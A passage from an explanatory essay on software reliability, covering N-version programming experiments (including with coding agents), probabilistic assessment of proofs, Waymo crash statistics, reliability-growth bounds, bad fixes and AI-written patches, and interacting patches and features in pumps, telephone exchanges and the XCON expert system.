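Four of the programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. Versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input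 in a million. They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several former students rejected the experiment. They called the programming casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever failure rates had been published. They conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair, because the inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty. A NASA-led study with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, supports them more strongly, because it also rejected the hypothesis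 that versions fail independently.

Voting reduced failures from an average of about 700 inputs in a million for a single version to about 40 for a majority vote of three versions, according to the figures in the reply. The published counts imply that the majority would have failed on about one input in a million if the versions had failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents that write and test code. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Again the programs did not fail independently. They had 429 coincident failures in a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the model or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures. Many agents made the same geometrical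 error, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and they consider this strong evidence for N-version programming. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average for single programs is about 173, which means that much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. A developer could have got much the same benefit by testing the programs a little longer and discarding the bad one.

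Experiments like these can disprove independence, but they cannot establish it at the level aircraft need. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two given versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is once in 10 million hours, the system is a thousand times worse than predicted, but a hundred-year test would probably not reveal a single coincident failure.

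A second version is still useful when the system has a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and any disagreement between them turns the lights red. Comparing the programs catches every failure except those in which both give the same wrong answer.

### Adding a proof to the record

The proofs described earlier are hard to combine with a failure rate, because a theorem about a program is either true or false. Rushby describes a way to connect the two that Littlewood had proposed about a decade earlier. It uses the idea of a *perfect* program, one that will never fail, however long it runs. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness because it also requires the specification to be right. The braking software in the Warsaw accident was correct but not perfect. An assessor who would never declare a program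 perfect might still be willing to estimate the probability that it is.

A perfect program contributes nothing to the chance of failure, which leaves:

> chance of failure = chance that the program is imperfect × chance that an imperfect one fails

Suppose an assessor reads the proof of the 64-bit pump, considers what could be wrong with the specification and the trusted base, and puts the chance that the program is imperfect at 10%. From tests, the assessor also judges that an imperfect program would fail on at most one infusion in 10,000. The chance that the next infusion fails is then at most 1/10 × 1/10,000, or one in 100,000. Someone relying on tests alone would need about ten times as many tests to support the same figure.

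Littlewood and Rushby applied the idea to systems with two different programs. In an aircraft, a complicated program often does the work while a much simpler one, the monitor, watches for dangerous behaviour and intervenes. Engineers can't simply multiply the two programs' chances of failure, because an input that causes one to fail may also be hard for the other. But a perfect monitor doesn't fail even on hard inputs, and whether it is perfect doesn't depend on the input. So the chance that the whole system fails is at most the chance that the main program fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor is *imperfect*. If the main program fails on one demand in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in a million. A short program with a proof of correctness is a good candidate for the monitor.

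One problem, which Rushby discusses, is that these probabilities are partly beliefs, and doubts about the two programs may have a common source. The same engineers may have misunderstood the aircraft when they specified both, for example, and the assessor has to allow for that separately.

Assessors also seldom have a clear idea of how often an imperfect program would fail. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from Littlewood and Strigini's research group in London, requires them to state only the chance that the program is perfect. The method then assumes that an imperfect program would fail at whatever rate gives the most pessimistic prediction. This rate is intermediate, because a program with a very high failure rate would probably have failed during the test, and one with a very low rate would rarely fail later.

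If the pump had a 90% chance of being perfect before it ran for t hours without a failure, the worst failure rate to assume for an imperfect pump when predicting the next t hours is about 0.72/t. Even with that assumption, the pump's overall chance of surviving another t hours is 97%, compared with the ignorant observer's 50%. Its chance of surviving another 10t hours is 93% under the worst rate for that period, compared with the observer's 9%.

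Nearly all of this confidence comes from the assessor's belief, before any testing, that the pump had at least a 90% chance of never failing. The clean record only raised the figure to 97% or 93%. The method is conservative about the failure rate, but it simply assumes the chance of perfection. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, a track record of eight perfect programs in a row would justify the 90%, but nobody can observe that a program is perfect, only that it hasn't failed yet. The calculation also still assumes that demands are independent, which is not conservative. On the other hand, a developer could fairly object that no sensible engineer believes the worst-case failure rate, so a good program may have to undergo more testing than necessary.

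### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

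Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which is enough only if nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to give a meaningful figure for deaths alone.

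Measuring the rate of more common kinds of crash takes fewer miles. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. A rate based on three crashes is uncertain, but with 95% confidence the underlying average for that distance is below eight, still far below 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, from about 1,024 to 183.

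These are Waymo's own figures, though it publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, separately studied Waymo's cars in four cities. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people usually report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate comes from only 64 crashes, according to Collision Repair Mag, and the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. The institute found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

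These numbers are specific to Waymo's operational profile. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo's cities get hardly any snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a rate below it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Fewer people could therefore be injured in those cars, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars. Crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle were down by 82% as well, and that measure doesn't depend on having a passenger.

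Software updates cause a different problem, because Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine driving by many releases. Waymo argues that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers routinely pool data from different manufacturers when they study emergency braking. The pooled figure has also been fairly stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison, after 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes was already 80% below the human rate.

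Pooling miles across releases is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far, but the pooled record is weaker evidence about a new release. Unlike a change in human driving habits, an update can reach every car in a fleet overnight, and so can any new fault in it, like those behind Waymo's recalls. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on Waymo's routes, so by the rule of three a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than they are. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance in weeks. Showing the same for deaths would again take 275 million miles, and by then the company would probably have replaced the release.

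Waymo evaluates each new release and makes a safety case for it before deployment. It later uses the crash record to check whether that process works, not to approve releases. That check is an argument from a track record, like the one Littlewood and Strigini analysed, and it supports the next release only as far as that release resembles the earlier ones.

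## Whether fixing faults one at a time makes software safe

Most software gets safer through repair. When a pump fails in use, the manufacturer looks for the fault and sends out a patch, then does the same after the next failure. If every repair removes a fault, the program must eventually have none left. This does little to protect patients unless it happens quickly and the repairs are sound.

### The worst case

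*Reliability growth* is the fall in a program's failure rate as people find and remove its faults. Most models predict it by fitting a curve to past failures and extending the curve. Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) derives a limit on the failure rate from the number of faults in the program at release, without using failure data.

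Developers will notice a fault early if it often causes failures, and they will remove it. A fault that hardly ever causes a failure may stay for decades, but it does little damage to reliability. The most troublesome faults cause failures at a rate somewhere between these extremes.

Suppose a fault causes λ failures per hour on average, and the developers remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that it is still there after t hours is e^(−λt). It adds λ to the program's failure rate if it is there and nothing if it is gone, so its expected contribution is:

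> λ × e^(−λt)

The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λt) × e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. At that rate the contribution is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, and no other rate gives more. A program that started with N faults therefore satisfies:

> expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N/(e·t)

For t = 10,000 hours, single faults of different rates compare as follows:

| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution to failures |
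|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 22,000 | one in 22 million hours |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | one in 27,000 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | one in 111,000 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | one in 1.01 million hours |

With 100 faults, the limit after 10,000 hours is about one failure per 270 hours. Hours on different pumps add up if a failure on one leads to a repair on all of them. A ward running twenty pumps day and night would reach 10,000 hours in three weeks, and in the worst case one of them would still fail about every 14 hours.

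Ten times as much use lowers the bound on the failure rate tenfold, which is slow progress towards the targets in aviation. Even a program with only one fault must run for 368 million hours, or about 42,000 years on one machine, before the bound falls to one failure per billion hours.

Real programs should do better than this, because the bound assumes that every fault has the most damaging rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of about four if the rates are evenly spread over five orders of magnitude. They also compared it with real records. In an experiment on programs with 31 known faults, most of the times to failure were longer than the bound required, and the worst exception came from a fault that a repair had introduced. A telephone exchange sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, though it later got worse again, apparently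 because engineers were installing it at new sites. For the exchange and two other systems, Bishop and Bloomfield took N to be about one and a half times the number of faults already found, but a developer at release would have to guess N without that count.

### Faults that hardly matter

Edward Adams of IBM measured how widely failure rates vary in practice. Adams's 1984 study traced failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products, and Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint the figures. The averages for the nine products were:

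| Average time between failures from one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The times are for one customer's use, so a 5,000-year fault is found only in a product with many customers. More than 60% of the fixes were for the two classes of fault that caused failures least often, and these fixes prevented about 3% of failures. The two classes that caused failures most often accounted for over half of the failures but only 1.4% of the fixes. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products.

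These figures help explain why a program with thousands of faults can still be quite reliable. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, points out that the time between Windows failures rose from about 300 hours to about 3,000 while Windows grew larger and presumably gained faults. The figures also support fixing faults as they cause failures, since those that cause failures most often are found first.

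Adams concluded, however, that once a product had been in use for a long time, a typical customer did better to wait for most faults to cause trouble than to install fixes in advance. Suppose a fix removes a fault that causes a failure every 5,000 years, but has a 1% chance of introducing one that causes a failure every five years. On average, the fix prevents one failure in 5,000 years and adds one in 500, so it causes ten times as many failures as it prevents.

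Rare faults matter more when failures can kill. If 10,000 pumps share a fault that kills one patient per 5,000 years of use, two people will die each year on average. Rare faults also matter more when software may be attacked, because an attacker who knows about one can trigger it immediately.

### How often fixes go wrong

The measured rates of bad fixes are well above 1%. Purushothaman and Perry (2005), in *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, studied the change history of the software in a Lucent telephone switch. Under 4% of one-line changes caused faults, and deletions of up to ten lines caused none. But nearly 40% of the changes made to fix faults led to further faults.

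The 40% figure depends on how one counts errors. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, an earlier paper on the same data, Purushothaman and Perry count a change as an error if a later bug fix altered any of the same lines. This wrongly counts some changes, because the later fix may have removed a fault that was already there. Purushothaman and Perry looked at a sample and decided that this was not a serious problem. The rule also misses any bad fix whose consequences someone repaired elsewhere in the program.

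Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), examined fixes to four operating systems, including Linux and a commercial system developed over twelve years. Depending on the system, at least 15% to 24% of the sampled fixes for faults found after release were wrong and affected users. Among fixes for faults in the timing of parallel threads, 39% were wrong. Developers who had never worked on the affected files before made more than a quarter of the bad fixes.

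Bad fixes raise the long-run bound on the failure rate less than poor diagnosis does. Bishop and Bloomfield treat a fault introduced by a repair like any other, except that they count its time in the program from the repair. If a quarter of all repairs introduce a new fault, including repairs of introduced faults, 100 original faults become 133 over the life of the program. The bound is then a third higher once all of them have been present for a while. If diagnosis is poor and the developers need three failures on average to find and remove each fault, the bound triples, from one failure per 270 hours to one per 90.

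Bad fixes are mainly a short-term problem. Under the theory, a fault introduced by a repair could still cause one failure every 27 hours ten hours after the repair, however long the program had run before. The theory also assumes that removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others, but two patches can conflict even when each is correct by itself.

### A patch that hides its fault

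Suppose the pump's maker responds to the overdose at 50,000 × 50,000 with the patch mentioned earlier, a line that rejects all negative products. The line works as intended, but 65,536 × 65,537 is 4,295,032,832, which wraps to 65,536, a positive number below the limit of 100,000, so the pump starts. The pump also accepts 100,000 × 42,950, which a nurse might more plausibly enter.

Before the patch, about half of all random pairs of settings made the pump fail. Now a pair causes an overdose only if its product wraps to a number from 0 to 100,000, out of nearly 4.3 billion possibilities, which happens about once in 43,000 tries. Over 100 trillion pairs still cause an overdose, but a tester would need about 130,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

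The patch has cut the pump's failure rate on random inputs by a factor of more than 20,000. But it has left the faulty multiplication unchanged and removed most of the evidence that would lead anyone to it. Some fixes to security holes in the Linux kernel have gone wrong in a similar way, when a developer dealt only with the visible symptom of a crash or overlooked the same mistake in a neighbouring module.

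Multiplying in 64 bits would have removed the fault itself. A maker who cannot tell the two kinds of patch apart can follow matklad's advice from the discussion of fuzzing and improve the tests before changing the program. The negative-product patch would fail a test that compares the pump's results with exact arithmetic for products just above 4,294,967,296.

### Patches written by AI

In August 2025 seven automated systems competed in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. They searched open-source programs for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, and tried to repair them without human help. Together they found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

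The organisers accepted a patch if the program stopped failing on the inputs that exposed the flaw and still passed its functional tests. The pump's negative-product patch could pass this kind of check if the exposing input was 50,000 × 50,000.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, and scores an AI tool's patch by running some of the project's tests. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches previously counted as correct failed. They then generated new tests to compare the AI patches with the developers' own fixes, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently on some input. Different behaviour can be equally good, but on inspection more than a quarter of the patches that differed were definitely wrong.

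AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, so these error rates are probably out of date. They are also not evidence that AI is worse at this than people, whose fixes to the telephone switch also did badly. The weakness is in the acceptance test, which a better model does not strengthen. Anthropic's project on open-source libraries used a much stronger test, a proof that the patched program would not crash on any input the theorem covered.

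### What a patch does to earlier evidence

Patching a program creates a new program, so evidence about the old one does not automatically apply to it. Test results are the easiest evidence to renew, because a computer can rerun all the tests overnight. This catches many *regressions*, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it.

A failure-free record is hard to replace after a patch. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), warn that reliability growth models are sophisticated ways of fitting a trend and will not reveal that the latest fix has introduced a new fault. The British nuclear industry therefore assumes that any change creates a new program, whose reliability must be demonstrated from scratch. To have 99% confidence that a reactor's protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, testers need about 46,000 representative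 demands without a failure, and another 46,000 after even a one-line patch.

For many patches, this rule is stricter than common sense requires. If the pump's maker corrects a spelling mistake on the screen, 10,000 hours of safe infusions are still good evidence about the dose check, provided the maker can show that the correction did not affect the check.

Proofs also need updating when software changes. Donaldson reports that re-verifying the seL4 kernel took about a person-year after its developers added reply capabilities, which let one program answer a request from another. The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had anticipated this problem in 1979, writing that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification." They thought someone might spend years verifying a program that would then stay the same, but real programs keep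 changing, and they saw no reason why a modified program should be easier to verify than the original.

The seL4 figures partly refute this. Proving the new feature took one person-year, a twentieth of the effort for the first proof, so the old proof clearly helped. That is still a lot of work for one feature, and a kernel that gained one such feature every month would need a dozen proof engineers permanently.

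AI may remove most of that burden. Donaldson thinks the 1979 argument would be much weaker if language models could update proofs as the code changes. Claude's proofs about libraries it had just patched suggest that they can, at least for simple properties. But a new feature usually changes the specification too, and someone still has to read each new version.

A proof does have one clear advantage when software changes, because rerunning it can reveal a new fault. Suppose the next version of the 64-bit pump accepts settings up to 4,294,967,295 instead of 2,147,483,647. The largest product is now about twice what the 64-bit arithmetic can hold, so at the highest settings the product wraps to a negative number and the pump accepts them. An engineer who reruns the old proof will get an error at the step about the largest product. The hospital's record of 10,000 hours without an overdose would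 be unchanged, so it would not reveal the fault.

### Too many flaws to patch

Until recently, software faults became known only as fast as people could find them. According to Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* (2026), Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other AI models to help find and fix 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in one month, more than it had fixed in the previous 15 months combined.

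Mozilla evidently kept up with the flaws it found. A project with fewer developers may not, and Bishop and Bloomfield's bound assumes that developers correct each fault immediately. If an AI model finds 40 flaws a week in a program and its maintainers can repair 30, they will have a backlog of 520 after a year. An attacker with a similar model could exploit any of these. After developers release a patch, attackers can also compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, which makes customers who have not yet installed the patch easier targets than before.

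So there is strong pressure to install patches quickly, but untested patches can break things. In the best-known case, which predates the present rush, the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update on 19 July 2024 that crashed 8.5 million PCs. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby uses this example in a talk on dependability. The update was only a data file describing suspicious behaviour for CrowdStrike's software to look for. By the company's account, the file used 21 fields but the software supplied only 20, so the software read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. The mismatch had existed for months, but no earlier file had made the software read the 21st field.

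CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already installed it needed repair by hand. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of its customers' machines, it might have crashed about 85,000 of them. But a gradual release also leaves the other 99% without protection for longer, which is dangerous if attackers are already using the flaw.

The more flaws AI finds, the more often organisations will have to choose between these risks. CrowdStrike's 2024 update shows how much damage one faulty update can do, but it is a single case and so isn't evidence that patches now cause more outages.

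### Whether proof could replace patching

Galois, a company that works on formal verification, argues that defenders will lose any race to find bugs, because they have to find every bug while an attacker needs only one. It proposes proving critical software correct before release, so that the proof becomes "the last patch you need".

The case is strongest for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay otherwise cautious about proof, attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities to them. As with Astrée, ruling them out doesn't require a separate specification for each program. Proving that software has no memory errors, or rewriting it in a language that prevents them, could make a large share of today's emergency patches unnecessary.

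The essay estimates from seL4 that the effort of proving that a program does everything it should grows with the square of the amount of code. By that rule, Linux, with 40 million lines, would take more than 100 million person-years without AI. Even if AI made the work ten times faster, 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years. Extrapolating from one small kernel to a program 4,000 times its size is risky. The essay also expected AI to speed up the work by only three to ten times over the next few years, and the proofs about Signal and 123 open-source libraries make that forecast look far too low. But those projects covered only selected properties or selected parts of the code, so they don't show that the square law no longer holds for full specifications.

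People also have to use the verified software. The essay's example is miTLS, a verified program for encrypting web traffic that took ten years to develop. Few people adopted it, partly because applications written for its unverified rival OpenSSL would have needed rewriting. Organisations that run power or water systems can be slow to install even critical security patches, so they are unlikely to replace whole programs quickly.

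Several of the verified programs described earlier still needed patches after verification. CompCert and HACL* both needed corrections, in unproved code or in the specification. A correct program may also have to be changed when its requirements change, for example if doctors learn more about a drug and a hospital lowers the maximum dose.

Formal proof is better suited to checking patches than to removing the need for them. If the pump's maker had given a solver the negative-product patch and the original specification, the solver would have searched for settings that still cause an overdose. It could have returned 65,536 and 65,537, showing the maker before release that the multiplication still needed fixing.

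## How patches and special-case rules interfere with one another

Two patches that are each correct on their own can make a program dangerous when combined. Reviewing them separately will not reveal the fault, because it comes from how they interact.

### A broken sensor and a blocked line

Suppose the pump has a sensor that measures how much drug flows down the line each minute. To catch blockages, the software stops the motor and sounds an alarm if the measured flow is less than half of what the motor should be delivering.

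Hospitals first complain about broken sensors. A sensor with a loose wire reads zero, so the pump stops needlessly, and a patient who depends on the drug goes without it. The maker's engineers notice that a working sensor never reads exactly zero while the motor is running, because the motor's vibration produces a reading of about 1 unit a minute even when the line is blocked. They write patch A, which treats a reading of zero as a sign of a broken sensor, holds the last pump rate and calls a technician.

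The second complaint concerns blockages during slow infusions. Vibration produces a flow reading of 1 even when the line is blocked. At 10 units a minute, that is well under half the set rate, so the pump stops as it should. At 1.5 units a minute, half the set rate is 0.75, so the vibration keeps the pump running. Another programmer writes patch B for the sensor's own software. The sensor now correctly reports zero flow when a pressure switch detects a blocked line, and the original rule stops the motor.

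| Patches in the pump | Broken sensor | Blocked line, fast infusion | Blocked line, slow infusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | stops needlessly | stops, rightly | **keeps pumping** |
| A only | continues, rightly | stops, rightly | **keeps pumping** |
| B only | stops needlessly | stops, rightly | stops, rightly |
| A and B | continues, rightly | **keeps pumping** | **keeps pumping** |

With both patches installed, a blocked line gives a reading of zero, which patch A treats as a broken sensor, so the motor keeps pumping against the blockage. Pressure builds in the line, and when a nurse clears the blockage, the patient may get the trapped drug all at once. During fast infusions, the pump is now more dangerous than it was without the patches.

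Each programmer could have tested one patch thoroughly on the original program and found nothing wrong. Rerunning those tests on the combined program might not reveal the problem. A test of patch B that blocks the line and checks the motor would fail, but one that checks only whether the sensor reports zero would pass.

Patch A worked only if a zero always meant a broken sensor, and patch B made that false. If the sensor sent a separate "blocked" signal instead of a zero, both patches could stay.

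### How many combinations there are

Fifty patches form 50 × 49 / 2, or 1,225, pairs, and a fifty-first adds 50 more to check, one with each earlier patch. Any number of the fifty patches may be active at once, so there are 2^50, or about 10^15, on-off combinations. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about 36 years.

With combinatorial testing, described earlier, nine well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of the fifty patches in all four on-off states. That small number understates the difficulty, because patches A and B become active only when a wire comes loose or a line is blocked, and a tester has to think of those situations and create them.

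Most pairs of patches cannot affect each other, and programmers can keep it that way, for example by dividing the program into modules that communicate only through narrow interfaces. If the fifty patches are spread evenly over ten modules, only 100 pairs share a module. Patches A and B were in different modules but still interacted through the interface. After patch B, the interface still carried a single number, but a zero had a second meaning.

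Another method is to give rules priorities, for example by ranking a blockage above a broken sensor. This works if the software can detect that both rules apply. In the pump, the blockage was already recorded as a plain zero when the reading reached the controller, so patch A was the only special-case rule that the reading could trigger.

Programmers can also give each patch its own variables, which no other patch may change. But patches that share no variables can still affect the same patient. Suppose a pump is set to infuse 60 units in 60 minutes and pauses for ten minutes halfway through. To make up for the pause, one patch raises the rate to 1.5 units a minute for the remaining 20 minutes, and another runs the pump for ten minutes longer. The patient receives 60 units if either patch acts alone, but 75 if both act.

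### Telephone features

Telephone companies met this problem on a large scale when they added services such as call waiting to their exchanges. Engineers call each addition a *feature*, and they call it a *feature interaction* when one feature changes how another behaves. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a customer who has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy. If a second call arrives during the first, the exchange can either signal the customer or forward the call, so one of the two features will fail.

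Some interactions between features involve several customers. Suppose Alice has a feature that blocks calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is on another call, the exchange must either connect Alice to Carol despite the block or ignore Bob's forwarding. Neither customer has two conflicting features, so checking each account separately would not reveal the problem.

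Bredereke (2002), in *Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements*, called feature interaction a serious obstacle to adding more features. Calder and colleagues concluded that the number of possible scenarios had grown too large for manual inspection or simple testing. Many researchers therefore first discard the combinations of features that are unlikely to interact, so that people can study the rest closely.

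Manufacturers also document which feature takes precedence. Avaya's *Interactions for Call Waiting Termination* (2012) lists features that switch call waiting off on a simple telephone, including automatic callback and data privacy. The section *Call Waiting/Internal Call Waiting* of a Nortel manual gives forwarding of all calls precedence over call waiting. With forwarding on busy, if one call is already waiting, a basic analogue phone sends the next caller to the operator, but one of Nortel's own phones with a call-waiting key does not. These are special-case rules about pairs of other rules, and someone has to revise them whenever a new feature or a new kind of telephone appears.

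A more systematic approach is to pass each call through the features in a fixed order, which settles most conflicts. Designers then have to find the right place for each new feature. Zimmer and Atlee, in *Categorizing and Prioritizing Telephony Features*, sort features into categories with priorities so that a designer has to compare each new feature with fewer existing ones.

Preventing all interaction would be a mistake. Zave stresses in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* that some features help each other, and that whether an interaction is good is often a matter of opinion. Patch B, for example, was meant to trigger the original stopping rule, but a tool that reported every interaction would report that one too.

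Formal methods offer a more useful definition, in which features interact badly if each has its required property when added alone but at least one of those properties fails when the features are combined. The pump must keep running when the sensor breaks and stop when the line is blocked. A solver could find that the second property fails when both patches are present. Writing a formal description also makes people state their assumptions, such as what zero means. In 2002 Calder and colleagues judged that most published work of this kind had only demonstrated the idea. The recent proofs about ordinary libraries suggest that the approach is now more practical, as long as someone writes down both properties.

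### Why old programs become harder to change

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, studied records from 21 releases of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its mainframe computers. The two IBM researchers looked for regularities in how the program grew and how much of it each release changed. They proposed that a program in use keeps changing until replacing it is cheaper, and that its structure decays unless people work specifically to preserve it. They called the second proposal the law of increasing entropy.

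Their main evidence is the fraction of the program's modules that programmers worked on for each release. For release number R, the fitted curve is:

> fraction of modules handled = 0.14 + 0.0012 × R²

The share of modules handled in each release rose from about 14% in the first release to 67% in the twenty-first. Over the same period, the system's fitted size grew from about 1,000 modules to 5,000, so the work per release rose from around 135 modules to more than 3,000. The programmers handled about eleven modules a day throughout, despite better tools and more experience, and releases took longer and longer.

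The fraction was also higher when the team worked faster. Belady and Lehman inferred that programmers under pressure made more errors and tended to remove the symptoms of a fault instead of its cause. People who had watched or taken part in the work agreed. Belady and Lehman acknowledged that the statistics alone are weak support for this, because they calculated the fraction and the team's speed from the same counts.

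Belady and Lehman also made a theoretical model of repair in which some faults stay hidden until programmers remove others. Each round of changes removes only some of the existing faults and introduces new ones. The number of possible histories for a fault doubles every round, reaching 64 after six rounds, even if the total number of faults stays the same. This makes it harder for a programmer to work out how a fault arose. The doubling follows from the model's assumptions, and they did not measure it in OS/360.

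The measured rise may have other causes, since a release that supports many new devices also touches many modules. Twenty-one data points are few, as they noted, though a second, smaller operating system showed similar trends. Herraiz (2013), surveying forty years of research on these laws, notes that most of the apparent exceptions come from open-source software. The law of increasing entropy allows exceptions because a team can spend time on restructuring, as the OS/360 team periodically had to. Three releases that each added far more than 400 modules led to an unplanned clean-up release, long delays, poor performance and, after release 20, a split of the system into at least two.

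### Ten thousand rules for configuring a computer

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, usually using a large set of if-then rules. R1, later called XCON, was one of the first to succeed in industry. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders for computers, added missing parts and worked out where each part should go.

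XCON had 772 rules when McDermott (1980) described it in *R1*. It had around 1,000 about a year after delivery, and Polit later gave the figure as 2,500 in *R1 And Beyond*. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, which is about a dozen changes every working day. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* gives a count of 10,129 for September 1988. In eight years the number of rules had grown thirteenfold, and the number of pairs of rules had grown from about 298,000 to 51 million.

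The rules in such a system all work on one shared collection of facts, here the state of a half-configured computer. The software repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, chooses one and carries out its actions. These actions change the facts, which can make other rules start or stop matching, so any rule can affect any other without mentioning it.

The Auckland course notes reproduce a rule with 14 conditions for putting one type of disk drive in a cabinet. The first condition limits the rule to one step of the task, which is a form of modularity. Others delay the rule. One requires that all disks on a different kind of connection have already been placed, and another that a certain type of cabinet has no free disk slots. If someone added a rule that kept one of those slots empty for cooling, the cabinet would never fill up, so the first rule would never apply and the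 drive would be left unplaced.

Neumann (1988) reports in *Configuration Expert Systems* that programmers had used various tricks over the years to make rules apply in the right order, and that new programmers maintaining the system found it increasingly hard to preserve that order. Some rules served more than one situation, so a programmer about to change one could not be sure what it had originally been for.

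Digital responded with a new language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it. RIME groups rules by subtask and gives each subtask a standard sequence of steps, such as suggesting options, eliminating unsuitable ones, applying one and reviewing the result. Templates restrict the kinds of rule a programmer can write, so the order in which rules run no longer depends on individual programmers' tricks. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version might be to maintain, but this is weaker evidence than a record of years of changes would be.

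Soloway and colleagues called XCON's performance satisfactory even as the program became harder to change, and Digital estimated that it saved about $40 million a year. Not all the changes to it came from rules interfering with one another. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the system's knowledge about products changed each year, and a company that keeps launching products has to update that knowledge in any kind of software. XCON kept working because a trained staff kept repairing it, so it is better evidence of how much work a large rule base takes to maintain than of how safe one is.

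### Exceptions that stay in their place

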